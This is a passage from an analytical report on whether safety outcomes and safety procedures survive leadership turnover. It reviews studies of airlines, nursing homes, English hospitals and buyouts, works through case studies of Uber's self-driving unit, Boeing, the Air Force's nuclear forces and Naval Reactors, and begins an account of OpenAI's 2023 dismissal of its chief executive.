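| Chief executive's characteristics and national conditions | −21% | 0.04 |
| Also adjusting for the board, finances and size of the airline | −17% | 0.07 |
| First model, but giving each airline its own underlying accident rate | −12% | 0.41 |
| First model, but predicting the time until an accident | −34% | 0.02 |

Without any adjustments, airlines whose chief executives had served more than 4.5 years had almost the same average number of accidents as the others. The model in the first row does not adjust for airline size, which could explain part of the 21%, because larger airlines fly more and so have more accidents, and their chief executives had slightly shorter tenures. The model in the second row adjusts for size but also for maintenance spending, which may be a mistake. If new chief executives cut maintenance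 and the cuts cause crashes, the adjusted estimate leaves out some of the harm they do.

Accidents could also shorten tenure. Khadivar and colleagues tried to keep this from distorting their results by comparing each year's accidents with the chief executive's tenure in the previous year. A crash in 2005 cannot have shortened a tenure measured in 2004, but an airline that was dangerous in 2003 may have fired its chief executive that year and still been dangerous in 2005.

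A hypothetical example shows that this could produce the whole result. Suppose 100 dangerous airlines each have a 20% chance of an accident every year, while 100 safe ones have a 5% chance. Chief executives make no difference to safety, but boards fire them after every accident. In a typical year, 20 dangerous airlines and 5 safe ones have an accident and appoint a new chief executive. Because most of those 25 airlines are dangerous, 17% of them can expect an accident the following year, compared with about 12% of the other 175.

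Comparing each airline only with itself would largely solve this problem. Khadivar and colleagues report that their main models do this by including a separate term for each airline, but their published results suggest that the models omit these terms. The models estimate the effect of a country's legal system being based on English common law, which would be impossible with a term for each airline because an airline's legal system does not change during the study. The reported measures of fit also imply that the tenure model estimates only nine quantities, which are accounted for by the variables in the table and a constant, with none left for individual airlines.

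The model in the third row does allow some airlines to be persistently more dangerous than others, and in that model the link with tenure is too weak to distinguish from chance. The link could still be real, because accidents are so rare that the data on tenure include only 96 cases of an airline having at least one in a year.

The study also does not record why chief executives left. A first-year chief executive may have replaced someone who retired on schedule, died or lost the job after a crash. The company's financial position under the successor might matter as much as the change of leadership itself. Khadivar and colleagues cite Madsen (2013), who argued that US airlines are most willing to economize on safety when they are close to their profit target. A successor hired to reach such a target could easily be in that position.

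### Nursing homes

US nursing homes have two main leaders, which makes it easier to see whose departure matters. The administrator manages money, staffing and operations, while the director of nursing is responsible for clinical care and supervises the nurses. Kwon and Bowblis (2026), in *Associations between nursing home leadership turnover and resident satisfaction*, studied turnover in both jobs at 752 homes in Ohio. They counted how often each job changed hands between 2015 and 2017 and compared this with 2017 interviews in which 23,154 residents answered questions about life in the home.

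The table compares the scores of homes that changed leaders with those of homes that didn't, after adjusting for ownership, staffing, residents' health and other factors. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the average overall score was 76.5. An asterisk marks differences that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Changes, 2015–2017 | Overall | Environment | Care and services | Caregivers |
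|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change of administrator | +0.39 | +1.00* | −0.03 | +0.56 |
| Two or more changes of administrator | +0.33 | +0.62 | +1.24* | +0.74 |
| One change of nursing director | −0.47 | −0.54 | −0.04 | −1.01 |
| Two or more changes of nursing director | −1.14* | −1.01* | −0.45 | −1.80* |

Residents were less satisfied, especially with their caregivers, where the nursing director had changed repeatedly. The difference in the overall score is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Scores in two areas were slightly higher where the administrator had changed, which Kwon and Bowblis think may reflect a "fresh start". Chance is at least as good an explanation, because they made 32 comparisons and would expect one or two to be significant at the 5% level even if turnover had no effect. The low score for caregivers is harder to attribute to chance.

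This pattern fits the chain from chief executive to worker, in which the managers closest to the work affect it most. But cause could again run the other way, since a nursing director may resign because a home is understaffed or badly run. Kwon and Bowblis compared different homes in a single year, so they could not check whether satisfaction fell after a director left. They may also have underestimated the harm, because they adjusted for how many nurses and aides each home retained. If a director's exit drove nurses away and care suffered as a result, the adjustment would hide that harm.

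A resident can also be content in a home that makes dangerous medication errors, so satisfaction does not establish safety. Kwon and Bowblis cite earlier research based on inspection records, including Castle (2001), which found that homes with higher administrator turnover had more citations for deficient care. This may mean that administrators affect compliance more than what residents notice from day to day, or that homes fire administrators after bad inspections.

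### What hospital chiefs report

Much of the literature on hospitals assumes that losing a chief executive does harm. Mathew, Liu and Khalil (2024), in *Factors associated with health CEO turnover*, reviewed 17 studies, 13 of them about health care. They list instability, loss of staff and worse patient care among the consequences of turnover. But only two of the 17 studies measured any effect on the organization, and the reviewers did not assess the quality of the evidence.

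Opinions about a departure depend on whom researchers ask. The review reports that most hospital chief executives think their own departure hurt morale, culture and relations with medical staff. Board members at rural hospitals in the northwestern United States said they would not rehire the chief executives who had left. The review also reports that within a year of a chief executive's exit, US hospitals changed their chief medical officer 77% of the time and their chief operating officer 52% of the time. A hospital can therefore lose the person responsible for clinical standards soon after its chief executive, although the review does not give the usual turnover rate for comparison.

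Mathew, Liu and Khalil (2024) interviewed 14 Australian hospital chief executives for *Causes & Consequences of Health Care CEO Turnover in Australia*. Most expected frequent turnover to damage trust, culture and budgets, and one thought that a departure disrupts a hospital for two years. The paper also cites an earlier Australian study, which found that hospitals with high chief executive turnover complied less well with their own systems for planning, monitoring and improving the quality of care. Staff described the shifting priorities as confusing and demotivating. However, that study concerns repeated turnover, and a single dismissal may not have the same effect. Hospitals with weak quality systems may also find it harder to keep a chief executive.

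### English hospitals

Between 12% and 25% of England's public hospitals changed their chief executive in a typical year between 2000 and 2013, so any strong effect of chief executives on patients' safety should be visible there. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, studied 469 chief executives over that period. The clinical measures included deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack, stroke or broken hip, readmissions, and infections with the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA.

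Janke and colleagues looked at 95 chief executives who had each run at least two hospitals for two years or more. A chief executive who was good at making hospitals safer should have achieved better results than expected at both, but clinical results at the first hospital did not predict those at the second. Chief executives who earned more than expected at one hospital did tend to earn more than expected at the next, so hospitals apparently paid for differences between chief executives that the researchers could not find in the clinical results.

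A standard statistical test seemed to show that individual chief executives mattered, but it was probably detecting good and bad periods at particular hospitals that had little to do with who was in charge. When Janke and colleagues randomly assigned the chief executives to hospitals on paper and reran the test, it found "significant" effects in all 100 random versions, even though the chief executives had never worked at the hospitals they were assigned to.

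They also paired about 200 hospitals that changed their chief executive with similar hospitals that did not, and compared their results from the year before the change to the year after. Clinical results improved by 0.13 standard deviations at hospitals with a new chief executive and by 0.10 at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely. At the bad end of its margin of error, a change of chief executive would mean about two more deaths per 1,000 heart attack patients, on top of an average of about 73. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because the calculation treats several measures from the same hospital as independent.

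Staff job satisfaction rose by 0.12 standard deviations at hospitals with a new chief executive and by 0.31 at the others. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. If the gap is real, a change of chief executive can unsettle staff without measurably harming patients within two years.

Strong outside rules may be one reason patients' results changed so little. The government set targets and published hospital ratings, and chief executives who missed important targets risked dismissal. A new chief executive therefore faced many of the same demands as the last one. The average MRSA rate in the sample fell by about 85% between 2001 and 2013, while hospitals changed chief executives every few years. This suggests that safety can improve greatly across a whole system regardless of who runs each hospital.

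Janke and colleagues are less positive about the government's role. They suspect that chief executives pursued political targets and tried to avoid bad news instead of improving their hospitals in the long term. They also point out that highly trained clinicians run much of a hospital's work, are hard to monitor and often stay longer than the chief executive. The median chief executive spent three years in a job, which may be too short to change much. A chief executive who suits the hospital may still make a difference. For example, those with clinical backgrounds had better clinical results at teaching hospitals, but this finding is based on few people and many comparisons.

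These results are less reassuring about abrupt dismissals. The researchers left out hospitals that had changed their chief executive in either of the two previous years, or whose new one left almost at once, because it was hard to find similar hospitals to compare them with. These unstable hospitals were the most likely to be in a crisis, and probably the most likely to have dismissed a chief executive. The study mainly shows that an otherwise stable hospital can change its chief executive without measurable harm to patients.

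### Workplace injuries after buyouts

Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them later at a profit. A single buyout can transfer control of thousands of workplaces, and critics fear that the new owners will cut costs in ways that harm workers. If abrupt changes of control were generally dangerous, injuries should rise after buyouts.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found by contrast that injury rates fell after buyouts, relative to similar workplaces. They matched 244 listed US companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 to official injury records from 13,452 workplaces, and compared changes in injury rates with those at workplaces of similar size in the same industries. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, annual injuries per 100 employees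 fell by 0.74 to 1.00 more than at the comparison workplaces, or 11% to 15% of the rate before the buyout. The fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth, which is consistent with new priorities taking time to reach workers.

Government inspectors who arrived without warning were also less likely to find safety violations after a buyout, which suggests that recorded injuries did not fall just because workers had become afraid to report them. The companies also do not appear to have just eliminated their most dangerous jobs, because employment fell mainly at workplaces where injuries were already less common.

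Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information, sometimes including injury figures, and monitored it throughout the company. The owners also refocused companies on their main business and streamlined work so that employees handled materials less often. Other research has found that companies invest more in information technology after buyouts, which may have made closer monitoring possible. Borrowing seemed to limit these improvements, since injuries fell less when the buyout left the company with more debt.

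Relief from stock market pressure may also have reduced injuries after buyouts. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose large shareholders traded frequently. Managers at these companies may have felt more pressure to meet quarterly forecasts, which a buyout would have removed. Cohn and colleagues consider this explanation speculative because such companies differ from others in many ways.

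Part of the fall may have occurred because private equity firms chose companies that were easy to improve. Still, a sudden change of control does not have to make work more dangerous.

A buyout changes a company's owner but not always its leader, and injuries fell less when the company replaced its chief executive. The new owners had probably forced out some of those chief executives, so this may be the closest that any of these studies comes to measuring a forced exit. Losing the chief executive may have disrupted safety work and offset part of the benefit of closer monitoring. Or buyers may have replaced the chief executive at the most troubled companies, where injuries would have been harder to reduce anyway. The buyouts still suggest that owners can make work safer by changing what they monitor, perhaps without removing the chief executive.

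### Telling forced exits from planned ones

Short leadership tenures at airlines and repeated changes of nursing director in Ohio nursing homes were both associated with worse results, but it is unclear whether the turnover caused them. The studies of airlines, nursing homes and English hospitals also combine dismissals with retirements and moves to better jobs. As with company performance after dismissals, an average effect near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. For example, if 20 of 100 departures were dismissals that each cut the yearly chance of a serious accident by 4 percentage points, and the other 80 were planned exits that each raised it by 1 point, the average effect would be zero.

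Research on other outcomes has begun to separate forced exits from other departures. Schools whose principal was demoted, for example, did not have the usual fall in test scores. It is harder to isolate the effect of forced exits on serious accidents because both are rare. The airline study has tenure data for about 1,080 airline-years (one airline for one year), and about 9% of them included an accident. If airlines dismissed chief executives as often as large US companies did in 2024, about one in 22 each year, the data would contain roughly 50 dismissals.

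Even if dismissals doubled the risk of an accident in the following year, a researcher would need about 150 dismissals for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With three years of follow-up at each airline, 50 dismissals would give close to the same chance, but only if the risk stayed doubled throughout. A 20% increase would still be far too small to detect.

Nursing homes provide many more cases to study. Almost two-thirds of the homes in Kwon and Bowblis's sample changed their administrator at least once in three years, and inspectors regularly record breaches of care standards. Ohio already requires homes to report in a survey how many people have held each leadership job. If homes also had to report why each person left, researchers could compare how inspection results change after dismissals and after planned exits.

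## Whether safety procedures outlast the leader: four cases

Dismissals and serious accidents are both too rare for good statistics. But official inquiries sometimes examine one organization closely enough to establish which safety procedures changed after its leader left, who could change them and what happened next. There have been such inquiries into Uber, Boeing and the US Air Force's nuclear forces, each of which had a serious failure within six years of losing its leader. By contrast, the office that oversees the US Navy's reactors has had no reactor accident since the government made its founder retire more than 40 years ago.

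### Uber's self-driving cars

Investors forced Travis Kalanick, Uber's founder, to resign as chief executive in June 2017 after scandals over sexual harassment and the company's business practices. Dara Khosrowshahi, from the travel company Expedia, replaced him about two months later. On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

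The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, blamed the crash mainly on the car's operator, who had been looking at a phone streaming a television show. The NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also blamed Uber's self-driving unit for assessing risks badly, supervising operators poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. It attributed these failings to the unit's "inadequate safety culture".

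The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it detected that a crash was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. By then it was too late to avoid her, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

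Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the braking system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was therefore the last safeguard, and Uber had weakened it a few months earlier. Each test car had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, soon after Khosrowshahi arrived, the unit gave both jobs to one person. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had made recording simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Managers could check on operators by watching video from inside the cars, but did so infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem.

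Little prevented Uber from dropping the two-person rule, which was only the company's own protocol. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The head of operations was responsible for both running the tests and judging their risks.

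The change of chief executive may have contributed to the crash. Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees in 2018 and reviewed internal emails. It reported that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would close it and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride, planned for around April. In November 2017, the product team asked engineers to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

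The unit's leaders had reason to worry. ABC15, citing the New York Times, reported that Khosrowshahi had considered closing the unit until a briefing in Pittsburgh in spring 2018 changed his mind. Uber's cars were struggling to drive 13 miles between human interventions, while its rival Waymo's averaged almost 5,600, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. A later Business Insider article reported that the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, wanted to show the new chief impressive figures such as miles driven. Using one operator per car made it easier to increase the mileage.

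This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The employees were anonymous, and some disliked Meyhofer. The engineers said they limited emergency maneuvers for safety, because a sudden stop can also cause a crash, and the NTSB accepted that a brief delay can be technically reasonable. Its statement of probable cause does not mention pressure to impress Khosrowshahi. If the employees are right, though, a successor can make work more dangerous without ordering anything, because managers act on their guesses about what will please the new chief.

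The unit was also in trouble before Kalanick left. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that the unit's cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, and that Uber blamed the human drivers before it emerged that the software was at fault. The unit was losing many engineers, and its previous head, Anthony Levandowski, also left in spring 2017. Kalanick had considered self-driving cars essential to Uber's future and might have pushed the unit just as hard had he stayed.

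Procedures changed much more after the crash than after Kalanick's exit. Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It created a safety department independent of the teams that developed and tested the software, and let any employee request a halt to testing.

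Meyhofer and most of the unit's other leaders stayed, which suggests that an organization can rewrite its safety procedures without replacing the people in charge. Whether the new procedures would have lasted is unknown. In 2019, Uber expected to need four to five years to complete its safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and checking that precautions work, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to another company, Aurora.

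### Boeing after two crashes

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019. His successor, David Calhoun, had sat on the board since 2009 and so had helped oversee the company while it developed the Max, though he had not worked in its management.

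Boeing began to reform its safety procedures while Muilenburg was still in charge, and the reforms continued after his dismissal. An expert panel ordered by Congress lists the changes in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration published in February 2024. In 2019, the board created a permanent safety committee, and the company decided that all engineers should report up to the chief engineer and introduced a confidential reporting system called Speak Up. Under Calhoun, Boeing made it possible to reclaim bonuses from executives responsible for safety violations and appointed a chief aerospace safety officer.

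Roughly 1,000 Boeing employees perform checks and approve designs on the FAA's behalf, which they can do properly only if they can refuse something their employer wants. In one reform, in 2021, Boeing moved the administration of this work away from its design engineers and business units. The panel concluded that this reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them, because managers could still influence these employees' salaries and the order of layoffs. The Office of Senator Cantwell (2024) argued that interference with their work continued.

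The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and found a gap between what Boeing had written and what staff understood. Many employees did not know the purpose of the company's safety management system, and employees in every kind of role doubted that it would last. Employees also doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers, but the panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved those reports. In some cases, managers could end up investigating complaints from their own departments.

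Boeing's leaders could also rewrite most of these commitments themselves. In August 2023, the company changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". The new wording may have made no practical difference, but no outsider had to approve it. Executives had little financial reason to care about the wording, since the product-safety measure made up about 4% of their annual bonus in 2022.

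Boeing's safety management system shows how slowly a voluntary commitment can progress. In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from a formal system and that companies should adopt one voluntarily. In a 2015 legal settlement, it promised to introduce one, and the FAA accepted its system in 2020. But by the time Boeing built the aircraft that failed in January 2024, it had changed chief executives twice since 2009 and the system was still under development.

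That aircraft, an Alaska Airlines 737-9, was at about 14,800 feet when it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Workers there had removed four bolts to open the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and nobody put the bolts back.

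Boeing required workers to create a removal record whenever they removed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have prompted an inspection once the part was back in place, but nobody created one for the door plug that blew out. The written instructions were hard to follow, and workers had received too little training in them. Boeing also assigned particular technicians to open and close door plugs, but none of them was working when someone closed this one, according to the NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

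Compliance with this procedure had been a documented problem for at least ten years. Boeing's corrections, which the FAA had accepted, had not worked. During those ten years, Boeing changed chief executives twice, from Jim McNerney to Muilenburg and then to Calhoun. The procedure stayed in place through both changes, but Boeing still habitually failed to follow it.

The FAA's panel found that many of Boeing's more experienced engineers and manufacturing staff had also left or retired during the pandemic, and that those who remained had less time to train others. The NTSB also criticized how Boeing handled the decline in its workers' experience. The collapse in air travel and the grounding of the Max probably contributed more to these losses than Muilenburg's dismissal did, but the losses still left the factory with fewer people who could open a door plug correctly without consulting confusing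 instructions.

After the accident, the FAA limited production of the 737 Max. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the agency gave Boeing 90 days instead of six months to plan its response to the expert panel and later agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing replaced Calhoun with Kelly Ortberg, an outsider, in August 2024. Any improvement since then could be due to Ortberg, the FAA or both.

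A certification arrangement that began in 2025 provides some evidence of improvement. Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks certifying that some new 737 Max and 787 aircraft were fit to fly. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that over eight months, the FAA's production-quality findings were similar whoever issued the certificates. The FAA returned certification authority to Boeing in July 2026.

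This is a better comparison than most in this field, because the same factories built the same aircraft in both sets of weeks. It suggests that Boeing's own certifiers were not noticeably more lenient than the FAA's. But Boeing's certifiers knew the FAA was comparing the results, and they might be less careful once it stops. Finding similar numbers or kinds of problems also does not establish that the aircraft were well built.

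Regulators are still finding violations at Boeing. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports a penalty for safety and production violations involving the 737. Boeing must also complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026). The Department of Transportation's inspector general has begun auditing how the FAA itself oversees aircraft manufacturers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

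### The Air Force's nuclear forces

In August 2007, a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and no one involved realized the warheads were real. The following March, the Pentagon discovered that in 2006 it had mistakenly sent Taiwan four nose-cone components for ballistic missiles. On June 5, 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley (Miles, 2008, *New Task Force to Examine Nuclear Weapons, Parts Control, Accountability*).

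Unlike Uber's investors, Gates removed the leaders specifically to improve safety. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who was in charge of the Navy's reactor program, had led a Pentagon review of the problem. It found that the Air Force had "lost focus" on its nuclear mission and that its leaders had been slow to respond, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*. Gates said that disciplining individual officers might help with immediate problems but would not fix "the broader issues involved", the magazine reported.

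Gates therefore appointed the Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Its report on the Air Force, *Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force* (2008), described a "dramatic and unacceptable decline" in the service's commitment to its nuclear mission and called for a single command to manage that mission, according to Government Executive's *Panel recommends major changes to Air Force structure* (2008). Schlesinger said that the nuclear forces were short of maintenance workers, security staff, supervisors and nuclear experts.

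The two dismissed men could not have caused all of this. The Air Force had paid less attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War, and the task force's second report found similar neglect among senior officials throughout the Defense Department. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports that the task force judged that the Navy had looked after its nuclear weapons credibly.

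The Air Force changed its organization considerably after the removals. The task force's first report, in September 2008, contained 33 recommendations that heavily influenced the changes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger Panel Issues Phase 2 Nuclear Report*. The Air Force already had 180 corrective actions under way by then. Schlesinger praised them but wondered whether the service would follow through. In 2009, the Air Force created Global Strike Command to take charge of its nuclear missiles and bombers.

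In January 2014, the Air Force revealed that officers who operated nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. It eventually implicated about 90, nearly half of the base's launch officers. Some had texted the answers to colleagues, and others had known about the cheating and said nothing.

The officers needed 90% to pass, but many believed they needed 100% to be promoted, because commanders used the scores to rank them. The tests were meant to reveal gaps in crews' knowledge, but the ranking gave crews a reason to hide them. The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base and made the tests pass-or-fail, which reduced the reward for a perfect score.

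Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, one internal and one led by a retired general and a retired admiral. The reviewers reported in late 2014 that the forces suffered from years of underinvestment, staff shortages and excessive inspections that focused on trivial errors. Crews at three missile bases had shared one set of tools for attaching warheads and sent it to one another by courier. The reviewers considered the weapons safe but warned that these problems could make them unsafe in the future.

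The cheating doesn't prove that the 2008 reforms failed, since it caused no accident and former missile officers said it had been common for much longer. The reforms may have made the handling of weapons safer, as no comparable lapse with live warheads became public in those years. But the new command did not change what young officers in Montana believed would happen if they honestly scored 92% on a test. Removing the top two leaders of such a large organization did little by itself to change what local commanders rewarded.

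### Admiral Rickover and the Navy's reactors

Hyman Rickover began running the Navy's reactor program in the late 1940s. He personally interviewed officers who wanted to join it and rejected poor work from contractors. Much of his power came from allies in Congress, who had protected him when the Navy tried to retire him. In November 1981, Navy Secretary John Lehman announced that the government would not extend Rickover's service again, and Rickover retired at the end of January 1982, a few days after turning 82.

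Rickover's departure could easily have weakened the program, because so much of it depended on his reputation. But on February 1, 1982, President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which gave the office much of the authority that Rickover had accumulated. In 1984, Congress provided that the order's terms would stay in force until another law changed them, so no president, admiral or navy secretary can withdraw them alone.

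The order makes the director responsible for the Navy's reactors from design to disposal, including setting and enforcing safety standards. The director holds positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and has direct access to the heads of both. The term is eight years, although the two departments' secretaries can shorten or extend it. The director must have technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion.

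The first successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, had commanded a nuclear submarine and knew Rickover's methods. Many engineers Rickover had trained also stayed, and later directors continued to interview officer candidates themselves. The office's own representatives at shipyards and laboratories report directly to headquarters. Separate examining boards regularly test each ship's reactor crew.

The Navy reports that its nuclear-powered ships have traveled more than 170 million miles without a reactor accident. This record has three important limitations:

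- It was just as clean under Rickover, so it shows that safety lasted, not that the order improved it.
- Much of the information is secret, and the Navy is reporting on itself.
- It covers only reactors. A submarine can still hit an undersea mountain, as the USS San Francisco did in 2005, killing one sailor.

Not everyone followed the rules, either. In 2007, the Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped checks of the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014, weeks after the Malmstrom scandal, the Navy disclosed that instructors at a reactor training site in South Carolina had cheated on qualification exams. Investigators implicated 78 sailors and concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy expelled at least 34 of them.

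As at Malmstrom, people in the Navy's program shared answers for years, even though the program had an expert director, a strong legal basis and continuity since Rickover. Investigators found the cheating at Malmstrom while looking into illegal drugs, whereas the Navy learned of its cheating because a sailor who had been offered the answers reported it. That report might be evidence of a healthier safety culture, or it might have been luck, since many other sailors had kept quiet.

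Rickover's removal was also less abrupt than the others. The Navy announced it more than two months in advance, no accident had prompted it, and a qualified successor was ready. It was more like a founder's planned replacement than a dismissal in a crisis, so the program might have stayed safe for a while even without the order. The order probably mattered more to later directors, who had neither Rickover's fame nor his friends in Congress.

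### What separates the cases

The table compares the four organizations on what could have helped their safety procedures to survive.

| | Uber's self-driving unit | Boeing | Air Force nuclear forces | Naval Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written authority | Company protocols that managers could change | FAA rules, plus company policies that Boeing could change | Military orders, with a new nuclear command from 2009 | Executive order from 1982, backed by law from 1984 |
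| Independent checks | No safety department and little state oversight | FAA oversight that failed to correct a known problem | Frequent inspections, often of trivial matters | Headquarters representatives and examining boards, all within the program or the Navy |
| Technical staff | Many engineers left, but the unit's leaders stayed | Many experienced workers left during the pandemic | Too few nuclear experts even before the removals | Many of Rickover's engineers stayed |
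| Successor's incentives | Cut losses and prepare to sell shares to the public | Return the Max to service and resume production | Repair the nuclear mission under pressure from Gates | Run reactors safely for up to eight years |

Naval Reactors looks strongest in almost every row, which makes it impossible to tell which advantage mattered most. It also differs from the others in ways the table omits. For example, it does not have to make a profit, and it had a long record of safe operation before its founder left.

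The cases also lack a control group. Suppose that half of all large, hazardous organizations have a serious failure or scandal in any six-year period, whether or not they remove a leader. Three organizations chosen at random would then all have one about 12% of the time. Uber, Boeing and the Air Force were not chosen at random, since such detailed inquiries exist because these organizations failed. The four cases cannot establish how often procedures survive a dismissal, but the inquiries show some of the ways procedures fail.

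Uber's two-person rule disappeared because the managers who wanted more test cars had the power to abolish it. A rule that only an outsider can change is harder to drop, which is one reason to compare voluntary promises with legal duties at AI labs. Safety management systems have been voluntary for aircraft manufacturers, but an FAA rule issued in 2024 will make them compulsory, so Boeing's next chief executive will not be free to abandon the company's system.

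But legal protection can also preserve a bad arrangement. The long term that protects a careful director of the Navy's reactor program from impatient superiors could make a careless one harder to remove. And Boeing was already required to document the removal of parts, so it needed another rule much less than it needed clear instructions for workers and a way for inspectors to notice a missing record.

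Outside checks work only if someone acts on the results. The FAA knew that Boeing's workers were not following the parts-removal procedure, but it repeatedly accepted corrections that did not work. After the door plug blew out, the FAA limited production, which cost Boeing money every month. The Air Force's many inspections gave crews a reason to look perfect. By contrast, the camera system that Uber installed after the crash checks the behavior that matters while there is still time to intervene, by alerting a supervisor whenever the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

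The cases also suggest that it matters which staff stay. Uber kept the leaders of its self-driving unit but lost many engineers, while the Navy kept engineers who understood why Rickover had insisted on particular precautions. Boeing lost people who knew how to do rare jobs such as opening a door plug.

The successor's incentives may have mattered most at Uber, because the new chief executive could close the unit and its managers knew it. At Boeing, Calhoun's incentives conflicted. His contract offered a $7 million award for meeting several goals, including the safe return of the Max to service, but the company also badly needed to deliver aircraft. The Air Force's new leaders had a strong incentive to improve nuclear safety and reorganized the whole nuclear force. Yet launch officers kept cheating on tests because their own commanders still rewarded perfect scores.

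## OpenAI since the dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and one of its founders. He returned to the job within five days. No other frontier lab's board has dismissed its chief executive, so this is the closest real case of forced turnover at such a company. But because the dismissal was reversed, the case cannot show how a successor would have treated safety.

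### Five days without Altman

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Two days later, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

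Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. The signers included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Gizmodo counts 738 signatures besides his, while *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* puts the total above 750.

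Late on November 21, the directors gave in and agreed to reinstate Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

The directors had a strong legal position. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making subsidiary. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, investors had no vote, and a majority of directors could dismiss the chief executive. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to shareholders.

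The directors did not control what OpenAI needed to keep running. Microsoft supplied the computing power and already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. The dismissal also put at risk a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, in which many employees were about to sell part of their stakes. The directors had no permanent successor ready and told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, while Altman could offer his former colleagues jobs elsewhere.

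### The board's reason and the evidence at trial

Futurism's *Under Oath* recounts the board's one public reason for dismissing Altman, that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board named no incident and did not mention safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

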